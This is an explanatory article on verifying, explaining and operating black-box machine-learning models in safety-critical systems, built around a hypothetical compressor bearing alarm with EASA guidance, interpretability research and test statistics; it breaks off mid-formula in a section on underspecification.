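# Unexplained machine-learning models in automated systems: verification, operation, repair and handover

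## What an unexplained model is, and when people need to understand it

In machine learning, developers build software by having a computer fit a mathematical function, called a model, to examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Banks use these models to score loan applications, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, carmakers to pick out pedestrians in camera images, and process plants to predict when equipment will fail. Engineers can measure how often a model is right, but for many models, especially neural networks, they cannot say why the model gave a particular answer.

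An *unexplained model*, more commonly called a "black box", is a trained model whose outputs the people responsible for it can observe but cannot reliably explain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the black box as a general concern with machine learning, because the models' complexity makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. How much the missing explanation matters depends on who needs it and what they have to do next. An operator responding to an alarm and an engineer who must approve the alarm system for use need different things from an explanation.

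### A compressor alarm

A hypothetical plant has a gas compressor, which raises the pressure of gas so that it flows along a pipeline. The compressor's shaft turns on bearings, and a bearing that fails at high speed can wreck the machine. A neural network takes in 40 channels of sensor data, such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and recommends shutdown when it predicts a bearing failure.

One operating hour in 1,000 precedes a failure. The network flagged 190 of the 200 such hours in the plant's records, or 95%. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, or about once every four days of continuous running. Hours that precede a failure are so rare that a single machine would have to run nonstop for about 23 years to produce 200 of them.

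An operator currently reads the network's recommendation and decides what to do, but the plant later wants to let the network shut the compressor down by itself. EASA's scale of automation was written for aviation but can be used here. At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action with the system's support. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, but the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved at all. The compressor alarm is at Level 1. Automatic shutdown would move it to Level 2 if the operator could still cancel the trip, and to Level 3 if the operator could not.

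### How a model gets its behaviour

The compressor network came from supervised learning, in which every training example carries the right answer. Engineers collect past hours of sensor readings and label each one: 1 if a bearing failure followed, 0 if it did not. The network is a long formula that turns the 40 readings into a number *p* between 0 and 1. What it computes depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters *w*, which start out at random values. For each example a cost function measures how far *p* lies from the label *y*. A usual choice is

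C = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is near zero when *p* is close to the right answer and grows without limit as *p* approaches the wrong one. The training program then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the cost, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∂C/∂w,

where η is a small step size. It goes through the examples many times in this way. When further steps bring no improvement, the engineers freeze the parameters and choose a threshold for *p* above which the system recommends shutdown.

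Nobody has written down what a failing bearing looks like. Even a small network, with 40 inputs and two inner layers of 64 units each, has 6,849 parameters, and any one output may depend on all of them.

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements. One requirement might be to trip a compressor if bearing vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for ten seconds. Engineers break such requirements into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code, a process they call flow-down. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to the line that carries it out, or a line back to the reason for it. If the compressor trips when it shouldn't, someone can find the line that caused it.

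This chain breaks almost immediately for the network. The code that runs it is a short routine of multiplications and additions with nothing specific to bearings, and another firm might use much the same routine to read X-rays. Everything specific to bearings is in the parameter values, which came from the records. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledges that flow-down may not fully describe the behaviour of such a system, and that nobody can separate this behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Mislabelled sensor records can therefore cause the same damage as a coding error in conventional software, but reviewers won't find the mislabelling by reading the code.

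### Secret, complex and unexplained models

The plant's engineers don't have a statement, shorter than the model's arithmetic, of which conditions lead the model to recommend a shutdown and why. The problem isn't concealment, since they can print out every parameter and repeat the arithmetic by hand.

A secret model is one that its owner withholds. A lender may score applicants with eight lines of rules that any clerk could follow, but refuse to show them to outsiders. Disclosing the rules solves that problem completely. A system is complex when it is large and has many parts. An airliner's flight-control software is complex, but its engineers can explain each function because they wrote it to meet a requirement, and a newcomer with time and good documents can learn it. The compressor network may remain unexplained even after its parameters are disclosed and someone has studied them at length.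 If a plant buys its network from a supplier who guards the parameters, the model is both secret and unexplained, and a contract that forces the supplier to hand them over removes only the secrecy.

Whether a model is unexplained also depends on who works with it. A model may be clear enough to the data scientists who built it but unexplained to the staff of the plant that runs it. It can become unexplained when the last engineer who understood it retires, even if its parameters stay the same.

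One broad response is to use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it turns inputs into an output, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few readings. The other is to keep the network and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for its share in one output. For a shutdown recommendation, it might assign 60% to vibration at one bearing, 30% to oil temperature, and the remaining 10% to the other 38 channels.

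An engineer may find those scores sensible even though they are wrong about the network, because they come from a second calculation with its own assumptions. *Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. It differs from the model's accuracy in predicting failures, so a bad model can have a faithful explanation, which shows its flaws. An unfaithful explanation can make the same model look sound.

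### Development and operational explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Because the suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information, EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. *Development explainability* covers what developers, certifiers and investigators need to know about how the model works. *Operational explainability* covers what users need to know, while using the system, about how it reached a result.

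The division is based on four groups of people: those who build the system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. EASA groups the investigators with the developers, although their work comes much later, because both want to understand the model in detail. They want to connect inputs causally to outputs, find the limits of the model's competence, and detect bias in the data or errors in some region of the inputs. Flight crews and air traffic controllers want enough explanation to understand what the system has just done and anticipate what it will do next. EASA adds that explanations should help build their trust, but this aim is risky on its own because operators also need to know when not to trust the system.

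An explanation can cover the model as a whole or one of its outputs. EASA reserves whole-model explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators, and thinks explanations of single outputs may serve everyone. The compressor example shows why both kinds are useful. An operator with five minutes to act cannot use a description of 6,849 parameters. A certifier learns little from the scores behind one alarm, because the certifier must judge the network for all its future operation.

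The agency included this scheme in the second issue of its non-binding guidance, dated March 2024. It has since drafted a third issue and invited comments on it until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft keeps the two kinds of explainability, according to the blog essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

### Who needs to know what, from design to handover

At the design stage, the engineers who choose the model need bearing specialists to tell them which signs of wear the sensors can detect, and over what *operating domain* (the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work).

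In verification, safety engineers and outside assessors need to know whether the network made its 190 catches by detecting wear or a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in use. If technicians had fitted a new type of sensor only to machines already having problems, the network could score well by detecting the sensor. The assessors' findings go into an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

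During operation, the operator needs to know what evidence this alarm is based on, how certain it is, and whether the compressor is still inside the operating domain. A *runtime monitor* can help with the last question. It is a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs while the model runs and can trigger a fallback.

Someone troubleshooting a wrong result needs to know which input, component or human action caused it, and whether the same conditions will cause it again.

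Engineers who retrain the network to update it need to know what has changed in the plant and which previously correct outputs the new parameters have altered. *Drift* is a change, after training, in the inputs or in their relation to the correct output. Worn sensors or a new grade of oil can cause it.

At handover, the new team needs to know what the old team learned about the network's limits and past failures. It also needs people who can still judge a bearing without the network.

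### What industrial practitioners reported

In *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) asked how far industry had come with such needs. They held 36 remote interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. Nineteen interviewees worked in industrial automation, seven in startups, five on autonomous vehicles, three in research institutes and two in technical associations. Data scientists were the largest group, with 11. The rest included safety and certification engineers, service technicians, sales staff and managers. Only one interviewee was a domain expert and none was a plant operator, so the findings about end users come from people who build, sell or service systems for them.

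The interviewees valued explanations most in conversations between data scientists and domain experts. Without access to such an expert, a data scientist can need months to learn enough about a process. An explanation gives the two something to discuss, provided it uses the expert's own terms. Many data scientists also used feature attribution to trace errors. Others doubted that the methods could handle complex models and relied only on performance figures and black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs. Explanations helped data scientists check whether a model had captured a meaningful relationship, but often didn't help them decide whether it was ready for use, which was the most important decision.

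Interviewees disagreed about who should monitor running systems and what they should monitor. Some would assign the monitoring to operators, service technicians or automation engineers, while others thought only data scientists could do it. Suggestions for what to monitor included the model, the incoming data, or only a business figure such as throughput, with an investigation only if that figure fell. Interviewees also disagreed about certification. Some thought an authority could test a model on hidden data without understanding how it works, while others expected authorities to require developers to understand their models in depth.

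Decker and colleagues then compared the interviews with the research literature and found that research and practitioners' needs often didn't match. Researchers had published methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, but these were not popular with practitioners, even though they would suit an engineer looking for mislabelled sensor records. Practitioners also wanted tools that researchers had not supplied, such as help in choosing a network's structure. Most research served data scientists evaluating a finished model and offered little to people in other roles or at other stages.

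The study has weaknesses as evidence. All six authors worked at Siemens, which also supplied some of the interviewees. They started from hypotheses that favoured explanation, such as that it improves testing, and they printed no direct quotations, so readers cannot tell how many people held a view or how firmly. The interviewees' complaint that standards for AI barely existed is also out of date. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025.

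### Opacity among the other risks of AI

None of those interviewees had to weigh opacity against the other dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts estimated the harm from each risk in their own field over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

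Lack of interpretability was not among the five risks rated most severe. Those were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information, with mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It was also absent from the top five when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of the panel. Still, the panel on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, even if governments and firms took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize belief, and that domain experts often assign extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

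The scale is better suited to measuring harm to societies than harm from single machines. Its middle level, "substantial", covers up to 99 casualties or a loss of up to $100 million, and few compressor failures would exceed that. The ranking also depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns and 20th by severity.

One reason to include opacity in a list of harms is that it can keep engineers from diagnosing a model's faults. The compressor network missed 10 of the 200 failure hours. If engineers cannot find out why, they cannot tell whether the next miss will come at random or every time the machine starts from cold, and a second sensor on the bearing might fix one of those faults but not the other. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving opacity off the list, because it injures nobody by itself. People are hurt when the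 model misses a failure or an operator follows a wrong recommendation, and a list with separate entries for system failure and overreliance already counts those accidents.

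## Choosing the model and the explanations at the design stage

The type of model engineers choose determines much of what anyone can later find out about the system. If they pick a neural network for a compressor alarm, they can add a post-hoc explanation, but they can't turn the network into a short list of rules. They also have to decide early which data to store, because an investigator can replay a failure the alarm missed only if the plant kept the sensor readings from that hour.

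### Starting from the decisions

Choosing the model and the explanation method together is safer than training the most accurate model available and then looking for a method that explains it. Engineers first list the decisions that people will have to make about the system, who makes each one, how long they have and what evidence they need. They then choose a model and an explanation method as a pair, rejecting any pair that cannot supply that evidence.

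The entries must be specific enough to rule out some designs. "The operator needs to trust the alarm" would fit almost any design. "The operator needs to know within five minutes which bearing the alarm concerns" rules out a network that outputs one number for the whole machine, unless an explanation method can link that number to a bearing.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020), which drew on advice from NatWest bank staff, lists people who may need a model explained, including regulators, consumers and the risk analysts who challenge a model before the bank uses it. An applicant who is refused a loan needs an explanation of that one decision, while a risk analyst needs an explanation of the whole model, so the bank would probably need two methods. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023)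 lists auditability separately from transparency for users and experts, which is a reason to plan the system's records at the design stage too.

The list also determines how simple an interpretable model has to be. Belle and Papantonis distinguish models that a person can work through unaided from models that a person can only understand part by part. An operator with five minutes could apply a rule with three conditions but would not have time to work through a sum of 40 separate curves. An outside assessor with a week could go through the curves one at a time.

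### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against explaining unexplained models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that engineers should instead build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared quantities, she writes, complex models often perform no better than simple ones.

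Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. Having so many inputs also makes typing errors more likely. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

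An unexplained model is also hard to combine with information it lacks. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually serious cannot tell how far to adjust a COMPAS score, which does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Similarly, a compressor operator who knows that technicians replaced a bearing yesterday cannot tell how much weight to give an alarm. A post-hoc explanation might help, but Rudin points out that it must differ from the model on some inputs, since otherwise it could replace the model.

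Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid more closely resembles the compressor example. Her team predicted equipment failures from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by examining its models, which revealed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. After the team corrected these, its most accurate models were simple.

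Rudin concedes that some application might require an unexplained model, though she had not encountered one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) turns the argument into a rule that teams should always try, for high-stakes decisions, to build an interpretable model as accurate as the unexplained one. A team can follow this rule without believing that the attempt will succeed.

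### Images, sound and raw sensor signals

The argument depends on inputs that mean something individually, such as blood pressure. A single pixel of a chest X-ray means nothing by itself, and a rule about it would be useless if the patient stood slightly to the left. Neural networks can combine thousands of pixels into edges, shapes and eventually organs without anyone specifying how. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision. But she maintains that engineers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy.

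Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, state that black-box models outperform interpretable substitutes in science and engineering. They cite work on protein folding and turbulence control, but their article is an opinion piece, not a systematic comparison.

The same reasoning applies to sound and long time series. A vibration sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second produces 72 million numbers an hour, none of which means much by itself. Engineers can reduce the signal to a few quantities, such as its overall strength and its energy at the frequencies where a damaged bearing ring vibrates, and feed these to an interpretable model. But they lose any warning sign they did not think to calculate, which a neural network given the raw signal might find.

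The plant could also use the network only to estimate bearing wear from the raw signal, and use a readable rule to decide on the shutdown. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that a complex model with a tightly defined physical purpose is explainable through that purpose. This claim is too strong, because the network could still rely on a shortcut to estimate wear. But technicians can check the estimate without waiting for a failure by opening a bearing and measuring the wear.

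### Comparisons on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

The compressor's hourly readings form a table, with a row for each hour and a column for each channel. For years the usual choice for tables has been gradient-boosted trees, in programs such as LightGBM and XGBoost. These add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. The result is hard to follow. A leading interpretable rival is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which also uses small trees but combines them into an additive model:

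log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of failure and β₀ is a baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve that scores one reading, and each fᵢⱼ is a map that scores a pair of readings. Suppose the compressor's baseline is −6.9, which corresponds to one failure hour in 1,000. High vibration adds 4.0, hot oil adds 1.5, and their combination adds another 0.5. If the other readings add nothing, the total is −0.9 and *p* is about 29%. An engineer can follow every step of this calculation, and a bearing specialist can question any curve.

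Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that an EBM costs little or no accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. EBM had the highest average, 0.9188, followed by LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168. Without the 16 synthetic datasets, on which EBM did especially well, it falls just behind LightGBM, with an average of about 0.908 against 0.909. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* also ranks EBM above XGBoost on regression tasks, in which a model predicts a quantity instead of a class.

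Rankings can make small differences look large. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 models, EBM among them, on 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. A lead of 240 points, for example, would give the higher-rated model an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−240/400)) ≈ 0.80.

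Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much. The higher-rated model could therefore win on 80% of the datasets while the average accuracies were almost equal.

The most accurate models have since become harder to explain. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own products, states that tabular foundation models now lead the TabArena benchmark, ahead of tuned tree models. Such a network trains once, typically on synthetic tables. It then makes predictions for a new table by processing the labelled and unlabelled rows together, without further training. Neuralk-AI's smallest model has 27 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the compressor network. Its output would depend on those parameters and on which of the plant's past hours the engineers supplied as labelled rows.

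A model's average score across many datasets is a poor guide to its score on any one of them. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using scores in which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to XGBoost's 0.716. On another it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, though a single decision tree reached 0.932. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas dominated the regression tasks. For classification, they found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help them predict which method would do best. The compressor alarm is a classification task, so its engineers will have to try several interpretable models.

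The engineers also need a stricter test than these benchmarks used. TabArena leaves out data that depend on time order, but a compressor at ten o'clock is in nearly the same state as at nine. If the engineers split the hours at random, the test set would contain near-copies of training hours, so they should test on later months or other machines.

Additive models can also be hard to read. An EBM with 40 channels has 40 curves and can have up to 780 pair maps. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these curves and maps are often too irregular for a specialist to check against established knowledge. His alternative limits each component to one smooth hill or valley over two inputs. With 15 components, its typical error on a bicycle-rental dataset was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM with pair maps and 100 for an EBM without them. Even a plant that has ruled out neural networks may therefore have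 to give up some accuracy to get curves that a bearing specialist can use.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. Reading the rules revealed that the method had rated pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die.

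The records supported this rule because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, they were at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as deleting asthma from the inputs, but could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. So they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

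The researchers would not have found this problem from a test score, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so a model that gave them a low risk was right. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that such predictions improve a model's test score. He adds that the model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know what would happen if it changed that care. Adding more test patients would have made the estimates for usual care more precise, but it would not have shown the effect of changing that care.

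The compressor records could have the same problem. If technicians reduce the load whenever the oil runs hot, few failures will follow hot oil, and a model may treat hot oil as a sign of safety. The model will score well on past data because the technicians were reducing the load at the time. If the plant later relies on the model to decide when to reduce the load, it will lose the protection the technicians provided.

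Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model of 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs, using records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model roughly matched them. It too gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The earlier project had not noticed the last two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gives the likely reason, which is that the rule-based method had produced no rule about chest pain. With the additive model, an expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve.

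Nobody confirmed what the original networks had learned, so the case is stronger evidence about the data than about neural networks. A curve also doesn't show what caused its shape. Caruana and colleagues found that risk jumped at ages 67 and 86 but could not tell whether retirement, different treatment or chance was responsible.

### What evidence safety standards require

A doctor could see from the asthma rule alone that it was implausible, but a safety engineer must often explain step by step how a failure would come about. Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, causing an error that can spread through the system. For example, low sun shines into a car's camera, the model fails to detect a pedestrian because it was trained on few such images, and the car doesn't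 brake.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) asked which explanation methods could supply evidence of this kind. They say that clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 require a safety analysis to identify the faults, weaknesses and errors in the sequence. Clause 11.1 covers shortcomings in the data, and clause 14.8 covers locating faults in the field. The specification lists causal Bayesian networks (clause 13.4.3) and counterfactual analysis (clause 9.5.4) as possible techniques, and its Annex D treats explainability as a property that affects safety.

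The authors combined ISO/PAS 8800 with three other publications. AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on building an assurance case for machine learning. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, and ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. From the four texts they derived 19 criteria, spread over seven stages of a system's life. They then scored six classes of explanation method:

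- SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides an output among the inputs by a rule from game theory
- GradCAM, which marks the regions of an image that most influenced the output
- counterfactual explanations, which show a change in the inputs that would have changed the output
- structural causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects and equations give the size of each effect
- causal tracing, which follows causes through a system
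- chain-of-causation traces, short texts in which a driving model outputs an action, its target and a reason

A method gets 2 points for a criterion if its type of output can satisfy that criterion, 1 if it can do so partly, and 0 if it cannot. For each stage, the paper takes the best score of the two causal methods (structural causal models and causal tracing), subtracts the best score of the other four, and divides the difference by the highest possible score. If the result is 30% or more, the paper concludes that the stage needs a causal method.

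Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. The output must contain a directed chain from cause to effect, give the size of the effect, allow for confounding (an outside factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect), and list the triggering conditions. Structural causal models satisfy all four and score 8. Counterfactual explanations come next with 3. The gap is

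(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%.

| Stage | Criteria | Lead of the causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None (tie) |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (chain-of-causation traces lead) |
| Verification | 2 | None (tie) |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | None (tie) |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Any threshold up to 50% selects the same three stages as the 30% threshold. Lowering the causal model's score by one point at hazard identification still leaves a gap of (7 − 3) / 8, or 50%. Structural causal models score 0 on none of the 19 criteria, compared with nine for SHAP and 14 for GradCAM. Yet Priyadershi and colleagues cite a survey of 84 papers on explainable autonomous driving in which SHAP was the most frequent method. They found no structural causal models at any stage in that survey or in a second one.

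### Why a ranked list cannot serve as a chain

Suppose SHAP attributes 60% of the compressor alarm to vibration and 30% to oil temperature. A worn bearing may have caused the vibration and then heated the oil through friction, or a blocked cooler may have overheated and thinned the oil, which let the bearing wear and vibrate. Both sequences fit the same scores because the scores don't show what caused what, and more accurate percentages wouldn't either. The plant has to replace the bearing in both cases, but if the cooler is blocked, it also has to clear the cooler or the new bearing will fail too.

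Priyadershi and colleagues base this point on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association from questions about intervention. The probability of failure when the oil is hot, P(failure | hot oil), comes directly from the records. The probability of failure if someone heats the oil, P(failure | do(hot oil)), may differ considerably, because warming the oil slightly in a healthy machine does not wear out its bearing. SHAP starts from associations, so it cannot show the effect of heating the oil without further assumptions about what causes what. Its scores also describe the model's calculation, so a cause that the model ignores may receive a score of zero.

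In one of the paper's examples, a driving model received deliberately brightened images as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. Its planned path was off by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind seven features describing the shape of the path and the scene. An engineer who read only the top of the list would have seen symptoms of the error but not the brightness change that caused it.

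### How far the rubric can be relied on

The result depends heavily on reading "causal" in Pearl's sense, as a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Standards writers may only have wanted a well-reasoned account of how a failure develops, and Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They derived some criteria, including effect size and confounding, from what the clauses imply and not from their wording. These criteria make causal methods almost certain to rate best. Engineers can also draw a cause-and-effect chain by hand from their knowledge of the machine, as they did before machine learning, and use explanation methods only to check parts of it.

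The scores measure the type of output, not whether it is correct. A causal model whose arrows all point the wrong way would still get full marks for containing a directed chain. The authors did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat it. All the authors work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving data and the model for their pilot.

That pilot shows how much correctness matters. The authors altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, then used software to infer a causal graph from the results. At the strict statistical threshold they had chosen, the graph linked brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the car's path. A looser threshold added fog. The graph never included motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor, although a simple comparison of clean and altered clips showed that all seven alterations had an effect. An engineer who trusted the graph could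 have left rain out of the hazard analysis.

The simple comparison did better here because the researchers had made the alterations themselves and knew which clips contained them. SHAP was also somewhat useful. When the path went wrong but the driving model's text stayed the same, SHAP placed the responsible alteration among its top five features 52.9% of the time. Priyadershi and colleagues accept such methods for finding candidates to investigate, as long as nobody presents the results as the causal evidence in an assurance case. The rubric is most useful for ruling out a method before a team spends months on it. To accept a method, the team still needs to test what it produces.

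### Choosing for the compressor

The plant's engineers train an EBM on the same records as the network and set its threshold so that it also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Suppose it catches 186 of the 200 failure hours, four fewer than the network. If the two models were equally good and the hours independent, chance would produce a gap this large at least one time in eight, so the engineers would have little reason to prefer the network.

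Suppose instead that the EBM catches only 172. The gap of 18 hours is then unlikely to be due to chance, and the plant may reasonably keep the network. The EBM is still useful because a bearing specialist can check its curves for patterns that come from the technicians' habits. The network may contain the same patterns, since it learned from the same records. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in this way, in a readable model that was less accurate than their networks.

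The plant keeps the network, and its engineers plan the following evidence.

| Decision | Person | Evidence needed | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the records good enough for training? | Data scientist and bearing specialist | Missing operating conditions and patterns caused by maintenance habits | EBM curves, with a causal graph drawn by the specialist |
| Can the alarm go into use? | Safety engineer and outside assessor | Results across the operating domain and a search for shortcuts | Tests on machines kept out of training, with feature attribution to find suspects |
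| Should the compressor stop now? | Operator | The bearing and readings behind this alarm, within five minutes | Feature attribution that has passed fidelity tests, shown beside the readings |
| Can the network stop the compressor by itself? | Safety engineer and plant manager | Chains from triggering conditions to missed failures and false trips, with the size of each effect | Causal graph, checked by deliberate changes on a test rig |
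| What must change after a missed failure? | Investigator | The condition that started the failure, separated from its symptoms | Stored readings and the causal graph |

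## Verifying a model whose reasoning cannot be read

The plant has kept the network, and a safety engineer has to decide whether 190 catches in 200 failure hours justify putting the alarm into use. Nearly all the evidence about the network comes from tests, whereas with conventional software the engineer could also read the code and the requirements behind it.

### What a test result covers

A compressor may have a written rule that trips it if bearing vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for ten seconds. A tester might try 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 millimetres per second, each for nine seconds and for eleven. These six tests support a conclusion about every other vibration level, because the tester can read the code and see that 12 millimetres per second follows the same path as 7.1.

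Nobody can extend a test of the network in this way. If the network recommends a shutdown at 7.1 millimetres per second with hot oil, nobody can say why it should do the same at 12 with cold oil. Engineers could assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs, but they would have to decide what counts as similar across 40 channels. Even if each channel could only be low, normal or high, there would be 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aircraft, states that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space.

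Software testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. A line that no test has run may contain a fault, so they write another test to reach it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

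Aviation has never relied on tests alone to show that software is safe. EASA notes that safety assessments usually give failure probabilities for hardware but do not quantify software reliability. Developers instead follow a strict process, which regulators accept as evidence that few errors remain. Much of that process is tracing requirements to code, but engineers can't trace requirements to a neural network's parameters. EASA therefore wants developers of machine-learning systems to estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode from measurements.

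### How many failure hours a test needs

Suppose the network misses a fraction *q* of failure hours, and each hour is an independent trial. The chance that it catches *n* failure hours in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. A miss rate is hard to believe if it would make the observed run of catches less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

After *n* trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound *q* on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*.

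To show a miss rate below 1%, the plant needs 299 failure hours without a miss. One operating hour in 1,000 precedes a failure, so collecting them takes about 299,000 operating hours, or 34 years on a single machine. The requirement rises to 473 failure hours if the network misses one, and to 628 if it misses two.

The network missed 10 of 200 failure hours, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. If the true rate were 1%, ten or more misses would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. A plant that needs a miss rate below 1% would do better to build a new network than to keep testing this one, and to test the new one on failure hours that nobody used to train or select it.

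Even these figures are optimistic, because failure hours are not independent. A bearing that is wearing out may produce ten failure hours in a row with similar readings, so the 200 hours might come from only 20 failures. If all ten misses came from one failure, the network missed 1 failure in 20, and the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.1% to 25%. Collecting 299 independent failures would take ten times as long, about 340 machine-years.

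The same arithmetic applies to an interpretable model, but its engineers have other evidence. If a bearing specialist can see that the predicted risk rises steadily with vibration, the engineers have a physical reason to expect sensible outputs at vibration levels missing from the test. The bound 3/n also assumes that future hours resemble the test hours.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

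A trained network's behaviour outside the test data may depend largely on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

They illustrate the idea with the early days of an epidemic, when the number of infected people grows as

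I(t) ≈ I₀ e^((β − γ)t),

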